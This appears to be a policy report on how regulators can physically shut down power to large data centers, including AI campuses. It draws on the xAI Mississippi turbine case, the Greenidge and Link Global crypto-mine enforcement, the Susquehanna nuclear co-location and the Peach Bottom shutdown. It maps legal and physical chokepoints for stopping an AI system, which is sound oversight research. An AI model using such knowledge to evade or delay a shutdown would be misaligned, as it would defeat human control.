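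The permit requirement, like New Mexico's authority over Jupiter's pipeline, works best before a plant exists. If MDEQ had required a permit in July 2025, xAI would probably have had to wait until March 2026 for one, as it did for the permanent plant, and Colossus 2 would have needed another source of power until then. Once a regulator has issued a permit, opponents have to show that it is flawed, show that the owner has broken it, or persuade the regulator not to renew it. New York, for example, refused to renew a permit for Greenidge, a gas plant that powers a crypto mine.

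A regulator can issue *administrative orders* without a trial. EPA can order a company to comply with its permit duties, but for a violation of state rules it normally has to give 30 days' notice first. The company can ask for a meeting before most orders take effect, and EPA can give it up to a year to comply.

Mississippi's order was a settlement. On July 30, 2026, xAI announced that it had agreed with MDEQ on a schedule to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*, 2026). The removal is scheduled to run from August 2026 to July 2027 (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*, 2026). On August 31, the company said it had shut down 11 of the turbines (Bennett, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, 2026).

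These are the only shutdowns at Southaven that an official order clearly required, and the lawsuit may have helped cause them. But the dates also match the state's original 12-month exemption. The first 18 turbines arrived in August 2025, so their exemption ran out in August 2026. MDEQ then gave some turbines five more months because the permanent ones were late. The schedule ends just before the oldest turbines would have been on site for 24 months, the limit in EPA's rule. So the order seems to follow the company's construction schedule more than its neighbors' complaints.

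*Daily fines* make running the turbines more expensive but don't stop them. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026), or about $45 million a year for a single continuing violation. The 27 turbines could power perhaps 270 MW of computers, which at Thomas's rates would earn around $3 billion a year, so the fine would be less than 2 percent of revenue. If a court counted each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, which a company in a hurry might still pay to avoid a delay.

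*An injunction* is harder to get. For a preliminary one, the NAACP has to show that it will probably win, that its members will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, that this harm outweighs the harm an injunction would do to xAI, and that an injunction serves the public interest. The October 30 ruling makes the first much easier to show, because Brown has already rejected xAI's main defense.

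The public interest may be harder, because the government's national security concerns could matter more when Brown weighs the consequences of switching the turbines off. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit Against Data Center* quotes her as finding those concerns not "relevant" when she refused to dismiss the case.

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act is the closest thing in air law to an emergency stop. When EPA has evidence that pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger to public health, welfare or the environment, it can ask a federal court to stop the emissions immediately. If a lawsuit would be too slow, EPA can issue an order itself. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days, or longer if EPA goes to court before it expires. EPA has to consult state and local authorities first but doesn't need their consent.

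EPA has rarely used this power. In November 1971, during a severe smog episode in Birmingham, Alabama, it took EPA only hours to obtain a court order that made 23 industrial plants cut their emissions. Rain cleared the air, and the court lifted the order the next day. In May 2021 EPA ordered the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands to stop operating for 60 days after it had showered nearby homes with oil. The refinery had suspended production two days earlier.

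Going to court under section 303 can also be slow. In February 2023 the federal government sued Denka, which ran a chemical plant in Louisiana, over its emissions of a likely carcinogen. The government dropped the case two years later without having won an injunction.

EPA would need evidence of dangerous pollution to use section 303 against an AI data center's turbines, and the behavior of an AI system wouldn't count. A large gas plant close to homes might provide such evidence, but a court could overturn an EPA order if it concluded that the pollution was a pretext.

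The bigger obstacle in xAI's case is that the officials who could act fastest didn't want to. MDEQ thought the turbines were legal, and the federal government wanted them to keep running. That left the NAACP with a lawsuit, which needs no official's approval but takes much longer. Officials alarmed by an AI system would presumably be more willing to act, although the military might also depend on that system.

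None of these tools includes a way to shut off the turbines from outside, so xAI's own staff would have to do it unless officials had the gas supply closed upstream.

### What would have kept running

The effect of stopping the turbines would have depended on the site and the date. At Colossus 1 in 2024, the turbines supplied most of the power, so an order to stop them would probably have shut down most of the computers. In 2025 the site got a 150 MW grid connection, and a second of the same size was planned. It also got Tesla batteries that could deliver about 150 MW, though batteries of that type typically last two to four hours at full output.

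The 15 permitted turbines are now a backup. In May 2026, xAI agreed to give Anthropic, a rival AI company, access to 300 MW of computing at Colossus 1, about as much as the two grid connections could carry. If an air regulator shut down the turbines today, most or all of those computers would keep running. They would stop only if the utility also opened its breakers and the batteries then ran down.

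Colossus 2 has depended much more on its turbines. In its July statement, xAI said the 69 temporary units "currently power" its facility, and the government's national security argument makes sense only if stopping them would interrupt Grok. An injunction in the summer of 2026 could therefore have stopped much of the site's computing once any batteries ran down.

The injunction that the NAACP wants would cover only turbines without permits, so it would cut off a smaller share of the site's power as the permanent plant starts up. The 41 permanent turbines have a permit that the state has upheld, and they can produce nearly as much power as all 69 temporary ones. If xAI keeps to the agreed schedule, it will have removed the last temporary turbine by the end of July 2027, and an injunction after that would not shut down any turbines.

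## Greenidge and Link Global: enforcement against crypto mines with their own generators

Crypto mines are the nearest precedent for shutting down an AI campus that generates its own power. A bitcoin mine is a warehouse of computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the owner of the first computer to solve it earns new bitcoins. Mining takes so much electricity that some companies put their computers beside a gas plant or a gas well. Officials have tried to stop several of these sites because of their emissions or noise.

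New York refused to renew the Greenidge plant's air permit in 2022, but the plant kept running for another 1,226 days, until the state settled with its owner. In Alberta, a much smaller plant stopped running at night six days after a regulator ordered it to.

### Greenidge, New York: three years of appeals

The Greenidge plant, on Seneca Lake in upstate New York, can generate about 107 MW. It used to be a "peaker", a gas plant that runs mainly when demand is high. State of the Planet's *New York Denies Air Quality Permit to a Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* describes how its owner, Greenidge Generation, increased its output to power bitcoin mining behind the meter. The plant also sells electricity to the grid.

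A plant of this size needs a Title V permit, a Clean Air Act operating permit that its owner must renew every five years. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC, 2022) announced on June 30 that, after receiving about 4,000 public comments, it had refused to renew Greenidge's permit. Rochester Beacon's *DEC denies Greenidge permit renewal application* (2022) reports that the DEC refused on the ground that running the plant would be inconsistent with the greenhouse gas limits in the state's climate law.

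DEC also considered what the electricity was for. Observer-Review's *DEC denies Greenidge air permit renewal* (2022) quotes DEC's finding that the plant "now primarily provides energy behind-the-meter" instead of only supplying the grid. But DEC objected to the gas Greenidge burned to power its computers, not to the computing itself.

The plant kept running after the refusal. Greenidge said it would operate under its current permit while it challenged the decision, according to Blockworks' *Bitcoin Miner Greenidge Faces Setback as Regulator Denies Permit Application*. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act allows this if a company applies on time to renew its permit. The old permit then stays in force until the agency has made its final decision and the deadline for going to court has passed, and a court can extend it further.

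| Date | Event | Days since the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2022 | DEC refuses to renew the permit | 0 |
| September 22, 2023 | An administrative law judge at DEC lets the refusal stand | 449 |
| May 8, 2024 | DEC's regional director upholds it | 678 |
| August 2024 | Greenidge sues in state court | about 780 |
| November 2024 | The court sends the case back to DEC | about 870 |
| October 14, 2025 | The state files its brief in Greenidge's appeal | 1,202 |
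| November 7, 2025 | Greenidge and DEC settle | 1,226 |

More than half of this time passed inside the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), the agency that wanted to refuse the permit. Greenidge didn't need a court until DEC's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024) ended the internal appeal. That month an official of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, complained in a statement included in Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation's Air Permit* that the plant was still polluting while it exploited the state's appeals process. But Greenidge was using a right that the law gives to every permit holder who applies on time, and DEC controlled the pace of the first two stages.

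Accounts of the November 2024 ruling differ. According to The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Renews Air Permit for New York Bitcoin Mine* (2025), the New York Supreme Court (a trial court, despite its name) overturned DEC's refusal of the permit. In *New York Supreme Court Upholds DEC's Authority to Enforce Climate Law*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that argued against Greenidge in the case, calls the ruling a win. By its account, the judge agreed that DEC could refuse a permit on climate grounds and that the plant's emissions were inconsistent with the law, but let Greenidge present more evidence that its operation was justified anyway. Both accounts can be true if the judge set aside this refusal but confirmed DEC's power to refuse. In practice, the ruling let the plant run for another year.

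DEC was about to hear that evidence when the two sides settled. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Greenidge agreed to add emission limits and reporting requirements to its permit application, and DEC agreed that the limits would make the plant consistent with the climate law. Both sides would drop their appeals. The new permit would last five years.

*New York reverses course, grants Greenidge new air permit amid fierce backlash* (2025) gives the company's account of the permit's terms. The plant has to cut its permitted greenhouse gas emissions by 44 percent by 2030, and its actual emissions by 25 percent. The cut in actual emissions is a better guide to how much the plant can run, because an owner can give up part of an allowance it never used without burning any less gas. Unless the plant becomes more efficient, burning a quarter less gas means generating about a quarter less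 electricity. Greenidge could make that whole reduction in its sales to the grid and keep mining as before.

Greenidge says an electrical workers' union welcomed the deal. Earthjustice points out in *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* that DEC reaffirmed its refusal three times, then dropped it a week before the hearing.

Because its plant was connected to the grid, Greenidge could make two arguments that the operator of an off-grid plant couldn't, though neither persuaded DEC. The first was about reliability. In its May 2024 decision, DEC had to consider whether losing the plant would make the electricity supply less reliable, according to WENY's *NYS adjudicated law judge upholds DEC denial of air permits*. Greenidge also argued that the refusal didn't comply with the grid operator's federally approved rules, which override state law (the Climate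 Litigation Database summarizes the petition).

The grid connection might also have let the mine keep running if Greenidge had lost its permit, which covers the generator and not the computers. That would have depended on how much power the connection could carry and whether anyone would sell Greenidge the electricity.

### Link Global, Alberta: quiet nights in six days

In Alberta, a company needs approval from the Alberta Utilities Commission to run a power plant. Until 2022, a plant smaller than 10 MW was exempt if its owner used all the electricity itself, the plant met the noise limits, and it didn't harm its neighbors or the environment. Link Global, a Vancouver company, started three gas plants for bitcoin mines without getting approval or finding out whether they were exempt.

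The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Addendum to Decision 26379-D02-2021* (2022), which reissues its August 2021 ruling, describes in unusual detail how an off-grid plant shuts down. The plant, in Sturgeon County near Edmonton, had four 1.25 MW generators and no grid connection. It burned gas from wells on the same site that belonged to another company, MAGA Energy. Bankes (2021), a law professor, writes that a well there had been "shut in" (closed but not abandoned), which made the fuel cheap.

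About 685 meters away is a residential community, Greystone Manor. Its residents complained about the noise through the fall of 2020, according to St. Albert Gazette's *Hearing delayed for company facing fine*. The Commission's enforcement staff investigated and filed a case on March 12, 2021. A week later the Commission ordered Link Global to shut the plant down every night from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and to confirm by letter that it had done so. The next six days went like this:

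- *March 19:* Link Global switched off one generator. MAGA had advised it to stop them in stages, to protect the equipment that processed the gas.
- *March 20:* Link Global emailed the Commission's staff that the units would go off that night.
- *March 22:* Enforcement staff passed on a resident's report that the plant was still running at night.
- *March 23:* The Commission concluded that Link Global hadn't complied and gave it 12 hours to send the letter.
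- *March 25:* Inspectors visited in the afternoon, then came back at 9:45 p.m. to watch the shutdown. All four generators were off that night.

The plant went quiet at night 6 days after the order, 13 days after the staff filed their case, and up to six months after the first complaints.

The engineering delay came from the fuel supply. MAGA found that it couldn't cut off gas to the generators while keeping its own gas plant running, so it had to shut down the plant every night too. This made the shutdown longer than the Commission had ordered, from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. A large AI campus is less likely to have this problem if it gets gas through its own branch of a pipeline, because the pipeline company can close that branch while gas keeps flowing to everyone else.

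The Commission accepted the gradual shutdown because its order had said to stop "immediately and in a safe manner", but it found that Link Global had broken the order by not properly confirming the shutdown until April 8. Until the inspectors arrived, the Commission had to rely on what a neighbor could hear and couldn't tell whether the plant was running. A utility can see from its own meter whether a customer is drawing power, but nobody outside the site had a meter on this plant.

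Link Global later put hay bales around the generators to block the sound. This brought the plant within the noise limit, which it had exceeded by at most 1.7 decibels in the surveys. By August 2021 the original complaint was no longer a reason to stop the plant, but the Commission ordered it to close completely on August 19 because it had no approval. Nobody had consulted the residents before it started, and the provincial environment department hadn't approved it or confirmed that it didn't need to. The Commission closed a second plant, at Kirkwall, partly on the same grounds, though its nearest neighbor lived two kilometers away and nobody had complained.

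| Plant | Capacity | Started | Stopped | Days without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkwall | 3.5 MW | June 26, 2020 | about August 26, 2021 | about 426 |
| Sturgeon | 5 MW | August 27, 2020 | nights from March 25, 2021; completely about August 26, 2021 | about 364 |
| Westlock | 8.9 MW | March 10, 2021 | November 30, 2021 | 265 |

The August 26 dates are the order's deadline for confirming that the plants had stopped, so either plant could have stopped a few days earlier or later. Vice's *Bitcoin Miner Facing $5.6M Fine for Starting Rogue Power Plant* reports that one plant ran for over 426 days, which is consistent with the Kirkwall plant. CoinDesk's *Link Global Faces $7.1M Fine From Alberta Utilities Regulator* (2021) reports that the Sturgeon plant had moved by October.

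Westlock was the largest of the three, and Link Global started it two days before the staff filed their case about Sturgeon. It ran for 103 days after the Commission ordered the other two to close. The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Green Block Mining Corp* (2022), which uses Link Global's new name, records that the staff accused the company of concealing what it was doing. They later dropped concealment as a separate charge and left it for the penalty stage. Link Global shut Westlock down after the staff asked the Commission for an order, so the Commission did not have to issue one.

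### A penalty the company struggled to pay

Resolving the financial penalty took much longer than shutting down the plants. Enforcement staff first asked for about C$7 million, their estimate of what Link Global had earned from generating power and mining bitcoin at Sturgeon and Kirkwall. The case then stalled for more than a year pending audited accounts that the company never produced. In December 2023 the two sides settled for C$346,500 plus up to C$60,000 in legal costs. Rocky Mountain Outlook's *B.C. company fined $400K for unregulated Sturgeon County power plant* reports that the settlement also barred the company from operating in Alberta again.

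Link Global paid the legal costs and C$140,000 of the penalty in January 2024, and asked for another month to pay the rest because it wasn't solvent. The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Decision on Application for Review and Variance of Decision 26379-D05-2023* (2024) granted the request. The company then paid C$20,000 more and asked for another seven months. The commission refused on March 15, 2024, when C$186,500 of the penalty was still unpaid.

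Part of the dispute was about who owned the mining machines on the site. At first they belonged to another company, Block One, which bought its electricity from Link Global, so under the approval law Link Global wasn't generating for its own use. Link Global bought the machines on March 8, 2021, four days before the staff filed their case, and the Commission accepted that it met the own-use condition from then on.

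But in October 2023 a director swore that the company had "never engaged in bitcoin mining" at its Alberta plants, which would help explain why it had earned so little. Both could be true if Link Global owned the machines and let other companies mine with them. At AI campuses, the owner of the power plant, the owner of the computers and the customer are often different companies too, so officials may have to work out which one to name in an order.

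In March 2022 Alberta's Commission abolished the exemption that had let owners of plants like these start up without applying, and it simplified the process for plants between 1 and 10 MW. New Hampshire and Utah, by contrast, have been exempting off-grid suppliers from utility regulation.

Mining sometimes continued after enforcement. In May 2024 the Commission fined a company C$10,000 for an unapproved gas generator that powered 87 mining machines in Brazeau County. Neighbors had again complained about the noise. The Canadian Press' *Alberta Utilities Commission fines another unlicenced power generator mining bitcoin* (2024) reports that the site now has a smaller generator, below the size the Commission regulates.

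### Forced cuts and seizures

Governments elsewhere have used more force, mostly against mines that didn't generate their own power. China's crackdown in 2021 was the largest. In Sichuan province, authorities told electricity suppliers to stop serving 26 mines by June 20. Mines there bought much of their power from hydroelectric stations, so officials could stop the mining without access to the computers.

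The cut stopped the mining but left the machines intact. Fortune (2021) reported in July on a plan to move a million of them, about a third of the world's mining capacity, to Alberta. An AI company wouldn't have to ship its chips, because it can send a copy of a model over a network to another data center.

Many Chinese miners went to Kazakhstan, where their demand contributed to power shortages. The national grid operator cut them off for the last week of January 2022. In March the country's financial monitoring agency said that 106 mines had closed, about half of them voluntarily, and that investigators had seized about 67,000 machines. Police in Iran, which also had blackouts, seized about 7,000 machines from an abandoned factory in Tehran in June 2021. Most of the mines in both countries ran on the public grid, often on subsidized power.

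Seizing the machines would also work at a site with its own generators, because police don't need to control the power supply. But someone has to go inside, and seizing many machines is slow. With a warrant for a campus the size of Abilene, police would probably take control of the buildings and have the staff switch the computers off, which again depends on people who know the site.

### How far mines resemble AI campuses

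An AI campus would face much the same legal process. It can run on the same kind of gas engines and needs the same air permit, and in New York its owner would have the same right to keep it running during an appeal. Greenidge's appeals took about three times as long as the 13 months Crusoe needed to build the gas plant at Abilene.

No operator in New York or Alberta physically resisted. Greenidge used the appeals open to it, and Link Global let the inspectors in and shut down its own generators while they watched. These cases therefore show how the law works and how it can be delayed, but not what officials could do about a company that ignored a final order.

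Stopping is also easier for a mine because its computers make independent guesses, so in a power cut they lose only the guesses they would have made in the meantime. Greenidge announced in January 2025 that it had sent more than 90 percent of its output to the local grid during a cold spell, which left little for the mine. A mine's owner can do this whenever selling electricity earns more than using it to mine bitcoin. An AI training run usually loses little work too, because it saves checkpoints. The larger loss when an AI campus stops is the owner's revenue and its customers' service.

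Project Jupiter's design calls for 2.45 GW, as much as 23 Greenidge plants or 490 Sturgeon plants. An AI campus is therefore easier to find, even without a noise complaint, but it also has more money at stake. Link Global's penalty was two-thirds of the C$520,100 in revenue that its records showed from its power plants. At the rates Thomas estimates for AI data centers, a 1 GW campus would earn the same amount in about 12 minutes.

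Mines also had less political support. When DEC refused Greenidge's permit, New York's legislature had just passed a two-year ban on some kinds of crypto mining, yet Greenidge stayed open and reached its settlement. An AI company may start with much more support, as xAI did in Mississippi, where the governor and the Department of Justice backed it.

Very few people would notice if a crypto mine stopped. When Link Global's computers went off at night, other miners' machines kept the bitcoin network running, and the Commission had no users to consider. A court deciding whether to shut down an AI campus could hear from companies that rely on its models. Those companies might need time to switch suppliers, and the campus's owner could ask the court to keep the power on until they had switched.

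## Susquehanna: a data center wired to a nuclear plant

Conventional US reactors depend on the public grid, so disconnecting a nuclear plant from the grid would normally also shut down the reactors supplying a data center wired directly to it. Without that dependence, such a data center might be the hardest kind to cut off from outside, because it doesn't need a gas pipeline and a reactor can run for up to two years between refuelings. At the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, the best-known direct connection, the companies agreed in 2025 to send the power through the grid instead.

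### How Talen wired the campus

Susquehanna has two reactors that can each generate 1,260 MW. Their majority owner, the power producer Talen Energy, developed a data center campus next to them. World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* reports that Talen announced the sale of the campus to Amazon Web Services in March 2024 and that Amazon plans 960 MW of data centers there.

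The plant normally sends its output to the lines of PPL Electric Utilities, the local utility. Under direct supply, the data center's lines connect on the plant's side of the junction between the plant and PPL's system, so power reaches the computers without crossing that system. Both the plant and the data center stay synchronized with the grid.

FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes a 2023 agreement between Talen's subsidiary, PPL and the grid operator PJM that allowed the data center to draw up to 150 MW from each reactor. The agreement required equipment that would keep grid power from reaching the data center and disconnect the data center if the plant stopped generating.

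In November 2023 one reactor had an outage, and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours when it should have drawn it from the other reactor. Talen's subsidiary paid for the grid services and installed more equipment. Now, if the plant stops generating, redundant signals open an isolation breaker that cuts the data center off from both the plant and the grid.

### Why FERC refused a larger connection

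In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an increase in the data center's load from 300 to 480 MW. The utilities Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP) objected that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying for it, which could shift up to $140 million a year to other customers. Talen's subsidiary replied that the $140 million was only what PPL would have charged to deliver the power, so it was lost revenue and not a cost. PJM's independent market monitor called full isolation from the grid an "illusion", because the data center would still rely on the grid for services such as frequency control.

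FERC rejected the request by two votes to one on November 1, 2024, because PJM hadn't shown that anything unique about this site made the non-standard terms necessary. Other companies wanted similar arrangements. FERC didn't decide whether direct supply was safe or fair, and the existing 300 MW stayed in place. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, calling the order a step backward for reliability and national security, since he saw powering data centers as essential to the country's lead in AI. RTO Insider's *ER24-2172* reports that FERC upheld the decision with the same split, and FERC lists an appeal in federal court.

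Talen and Amazon then agreed on an arrangement that, according to Talen, didn't need FERC's approval. In June 2025 they signed a contract for up to 1,920 MW through 2042. Under the contract, the plant feeds the grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and PPL delivers the electricity, according to Converge Digest's *Amazon expands nuclear power with Talen Energy*. The existing data center was due to switch to this arrangement during a refueling outage in spring 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania*. It is unclear whether that has happened. Talen Energy's November 2026 announcement, *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*, mentions the Amazon contract but not the rewiring.

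### Why a conventional reactor needs the grid

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. At full power, each Susquehanna reactor produces nearly 4,000 MW of heat, about a third of which becomes electricity. Just after a shutdown, it produces roughly 6 percent as much heat, or 240 MW, and a day later around 20 MW. Pumps have to carry this heat away, and their main source of electricity is the grid.

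Federal rules therefore require a conventional plant to have two separate circuits from the grid as well as its own emergency generators, usually diesels. If neither circuit is available, the plant's license typically lets it keep running for only about a day.

The plant also needs the grid to take most of its output. Suppose both Susquehanna reactors are at full output, with the data center wired directly to them, and PPL disconnects every line between the plant and the grid. The turbines are receiving enough steam to generate 2,520 MW but have at most 300 MW of load, so they start to speed up. To protect them, their controls close the steam valves within a fraction of a second. Steam then backs up toward the reactors, and the protection system inserts the control rods, which stop the chain reaction within seconds. The emergency diesel generators start and power the plant's safety systems,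 but not the data center.

In the blackout of August 2003, nine US reactors shut down automatically. Four Canadian reactors also lost their grid connection but kept running at reduced power, so a reactor's dependence on the grid comes partly from the plant's design.

Both sides in the Susquehanna case accepted that US nuclear plants need the grid. Exelon and AEP argued that nuclear plants can't operate in isolation from it. Constellation, which supported Talen and owns more US reactors than any other company, described the plants' synchronization with the grid as "mandatory".

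Disconnecting a nuclear plant from the grid would still be a poor way to stop it, because doing so cuts the main power supply to the cooling pumps just when the reactors need cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can instead order a controlled shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom in 1987.

### What happens to the computers

With direct supply, an automatic shutdown (a "trip") of the reactor that feeds the data center opens the isolation breaker, and the computers run on whatever batteries and generators Amazon has on site. The other reactor could take over, but not necessarily soon. The agreement that FERC rejected would have banned automatic switching to the second reactor and required PJM's permission for each switch, because other customers count on that reactor's output.

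When the data center gets its power through the grid, it and the plant have separate grid connections, and only the contract links them. If a reactor trips, other power plants on the grid replace the lost power within seconds, and Talen and Amazon settle the cost under their contract. Losing both reactors at once would disturb the grid more, and the data center's controls might respond to the voltage dip by switching to backup power, as happened at many data centers in Virginia.

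| Event | Direct supply | Supply through the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor feeding the data center trips | Amazon's own backup takes over, then possibly the other reactor | Other plants on the grid take over |
| Both reactors trip | Only Amazon's own backup is left | Other plants on the grid take over |
| PPL opens the plant's grid connection | Both reactors normally trip, leaving only Amazon's own backup | The reactors normally trip, but the computers stay on grid power |
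| PPL opens the data center's grid connection | Doesn't apply, as there isn't one | Amazon's own backup takes over while the reactors keep running |

Under direct supply, PPL can't disconnect the data center without taking a 2,520 MW power plant away from everyone else. Talen's staff could presumably open the isolation breaker by hand, which would cut the supply without Amazon's help or a reactor shutdown. The contract that promises Amazon more power also makes its supply easier to cut, because after the rewiring PPL can disconnect the data center without disconnecting the plant.

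### The rules since 2025

In December 2025, FERC replaced case-by-case agreements in PJM with general rules. A power plant that wants to supply a data center next door must name a customer who will take transmission service for the data center. Otherwise, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025), the plant has to leave PJM's system and supply the data center "fully islanded". A gas plant can do that but a conventional reactor can't, so a data center beside a conventional reactor has to stay tied to the grid.

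The new services let a data center buy less than its full demand from the grid. For example, if a reactor supplied 800 MW to a 1,000 MW data center, the customer could contract for the other 200 MW on either firm or interruptible terms.

That only works if the data center stays within its limit when the reactor trips. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued in June, therefore requires customers to have controls that cap how much power they draw. A customer that uses an automatic protection scheme must have a separate backup scheme that can do the whole job if the first fails. After a second malfunction, PJM must end that service agreement. FERC also opened the new services to other sites with generation behind the meter, so a gas-powered campus can use them too.

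As under Senate Bill 6 in Texas, a campus can comply with these limits by switching to its own generators.

Developers also argued that PJM didn't need the power to ban customers from the new services, because utilities could manually disconnect any site that put the grid at serious risk. PJM answered that suddenly cutting off a large load without coordination could cause failures to spread. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, a supplier in the region, wanted FERC to consider protecting utilities from damages claims if they had to disconnect such a customer. A utility that received an urgent request to cut off an AI data center would probably worry about both the stability of its grid and a lawsuit from the customer.

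### Reactors that could run without the grid

Some newer reactor designs would not depend on the grid. NuScale says that a plant with several of its small reactors can run while disconnected from the grid, which is called island operation. One reactor powers the plant's own equipment, and the others can stay on without a load by sending their steam around the turbines to a condenser. After a shutdown, a large pool of water absorbs the heat without pumps. Other makers of small reactors claim similar abilities, but none appeared to be supplying a commercial data center by early December 2026.

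An off-grid reactor powering AI training would also need batteries or some other way to absorb swings in the load. A witness for Exelon and AEP told FERC that nuclear plants typically don't adjust their output to follow a changing load, so other generators on the grid do it for them.

A campus with such a reactor would have no utility breaker or gas valve outside the fence, and the reactor's fuel could last for years. Cutting the campus's power would mean shutting down the reactor or opening breakers on the site.

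### Most nuclear deals go through the grid

Technology companies have announced many nuclear deals since 2024. In most of them, the reactor supplies the public grid and the technology company pays for a share of its output, although headlines often describe the reactors as powering AI.

Amazon's 690 MW deal at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, announced on October 1, 2026, is typical. Constellation and Amazon say all the plant's electricity will keep flowing to the PJM grid "just as it does now". Five days later, Google and Constellation announced a contract for 890 MW of new capacity from upgrades at 11 reactors, and another for 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants. The larger contract isn't tied to any particular plant, according to ZeroHedge's *Google Plugs Into Constellation’s Nuclear Reactors* (2026).

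Two closed reactors that are being restarted will also feed their regional grids. Constellation is reopening one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania because a contract with Microsoft made it worthwhile, and Google is backing the restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa.

| Buyer | Source | Size of the contract | Where the plant sends its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island restart | 835 MW | PJM grid |
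| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 MW | Midwestern grid |
| Google | Duane Arnold restart | most of about 615 MW | Midwestern grid |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs | 690 MW | PJM grid |
| Google | Upgrades at 11 reactors | 890 MW | PJM grid |
| Google | Constellation's existing plants | 2,700 MW | PJM grid |
| Amazon | Susquehanna | up to 1,920 MW | PJM grid, after the rewiring |

Together these contracts cover up to 8.8 GW. The only direct connection among them is at Susquehanna, and it is limited to 300 MW, about 3 percent of the total.

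A contract like this doesn't make a data center more independent. If Three Mile Island shut down, Microsoft's computers would keep running on power from other plants. If a utility disconnected one of Microsoft's data centers, the reactor would keep running and supply other customers.

The contracts may still affect who loses power in a shortage. ZeroHedge, relaying a Reuters report, writes that PJM has proposed that new data centers either bring their own power or accept a remote cut-off when demand peaks. Google and Constellation call their deal "a direct response" to that proposal. If PJM counts such a contract as bringing power, Google's new data centers could avoid the remote cut-off, even though they would use the same lines as data centers without a contract. The local utility could still cut their power by opening its breaker.

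## Peach Bottom, 1987: how the nuclear regulator shuts a reactor, and who operates it

On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because its operators had been sleeping in the control room. By the next day, the plant's staff had stopped and cooled the only reactor that was running. The company running the plant then needed two years to get permission to restart.

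The NRC acted because it no longer trusted the company to run the plant safely. It is much less clear whether it could shut down a well-run reactor because a customer was using the electricity for something dangerous.

### A week to the order, a day to shut down

Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom's two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, which could each generate about 1,100 MW. On March 24, the NRC's regional office received a tip about the operators. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), investigators established within a week that control room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift, and that their managers either knew or should have known.

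The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* adds that operators had played video games and sometimes left the control room area unattended. An NRC official testified that on one occasion three of four operators and their shift superintendent were asleep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

Victor Stello, the agency's most senior staff official, issued the order on March 31. He found that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety" (quoted in Lochbaum 2018, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

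Unit 2 was already down for refueling. Unit 3 had to reach cold shutdown within 36 hours, the Los Angeles Times reported that day in *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. In cold shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped and the water in the reactor is below its boiling point. *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (Linville, 1987) dates Unit 3's cold shutdown from April 1, so the staff took less than two days and probably met the deadline.

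A reactor stops generating electricity well before it is cold. In a routine shutdown, operators insert the control rods in stages, reduce the power and disconnect the generator. Then they cool the water, which in a reactor of this type starts at about 545°F. They typically limit the cooling to 100°F an hour to protect the metal, so getting down to 200°F takes about three and a half hours at the fastest:

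(545 − 200) ÷ 100 = 3.45 hours

In an emergency, an operator can instead trigger a "scram", which inserts all the control rods within seconds and would leave a directly wired data center on its backup sources. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Peach Bottom Unit 3 Inservice Inspection* (1990) dates the outage from March 31, which suggests that Unit 3 stopped generating on the day of the order.

The NRC ordered the shutdown just a week after the tip, but it had known about problems at the plant for much longer. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) records that in June 1985, 21 months before the order, an inspector saw an operator who appeared to be asleep on duty. The NRC met with the company about it. A year later it proposed a fine for operators' errors, after three earlier fines.

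### Two years to restart

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 1987 | NRC issues the order | 0 |
| April 1, 1987 | Unit 3 is in cold shutdown | 1 |
| August 7, 1987 | Company submits its first restart plan | 129 |
| October 8, 1987 | NRC staff set that plan aside | 191 |
| April 8, 1988 | Company submits a revised plan | 374 |
| October 1988 | NRC staff accept the revised plan | about 565 |
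| April 17, 1989 | NRC commissioners lift the order | 748 |
| May 22, 1989 | Unit 2's outage ends | 783 |
| November 11 or December 11, 1989 | Unit 3's outage ends | 956 or 986 |

The company gives the November date for Unit 3, and Lochbaum gives the December one. The order did not cause all of that delay, because the company also used the outage to replace the pipes that circulate water through the reactor.

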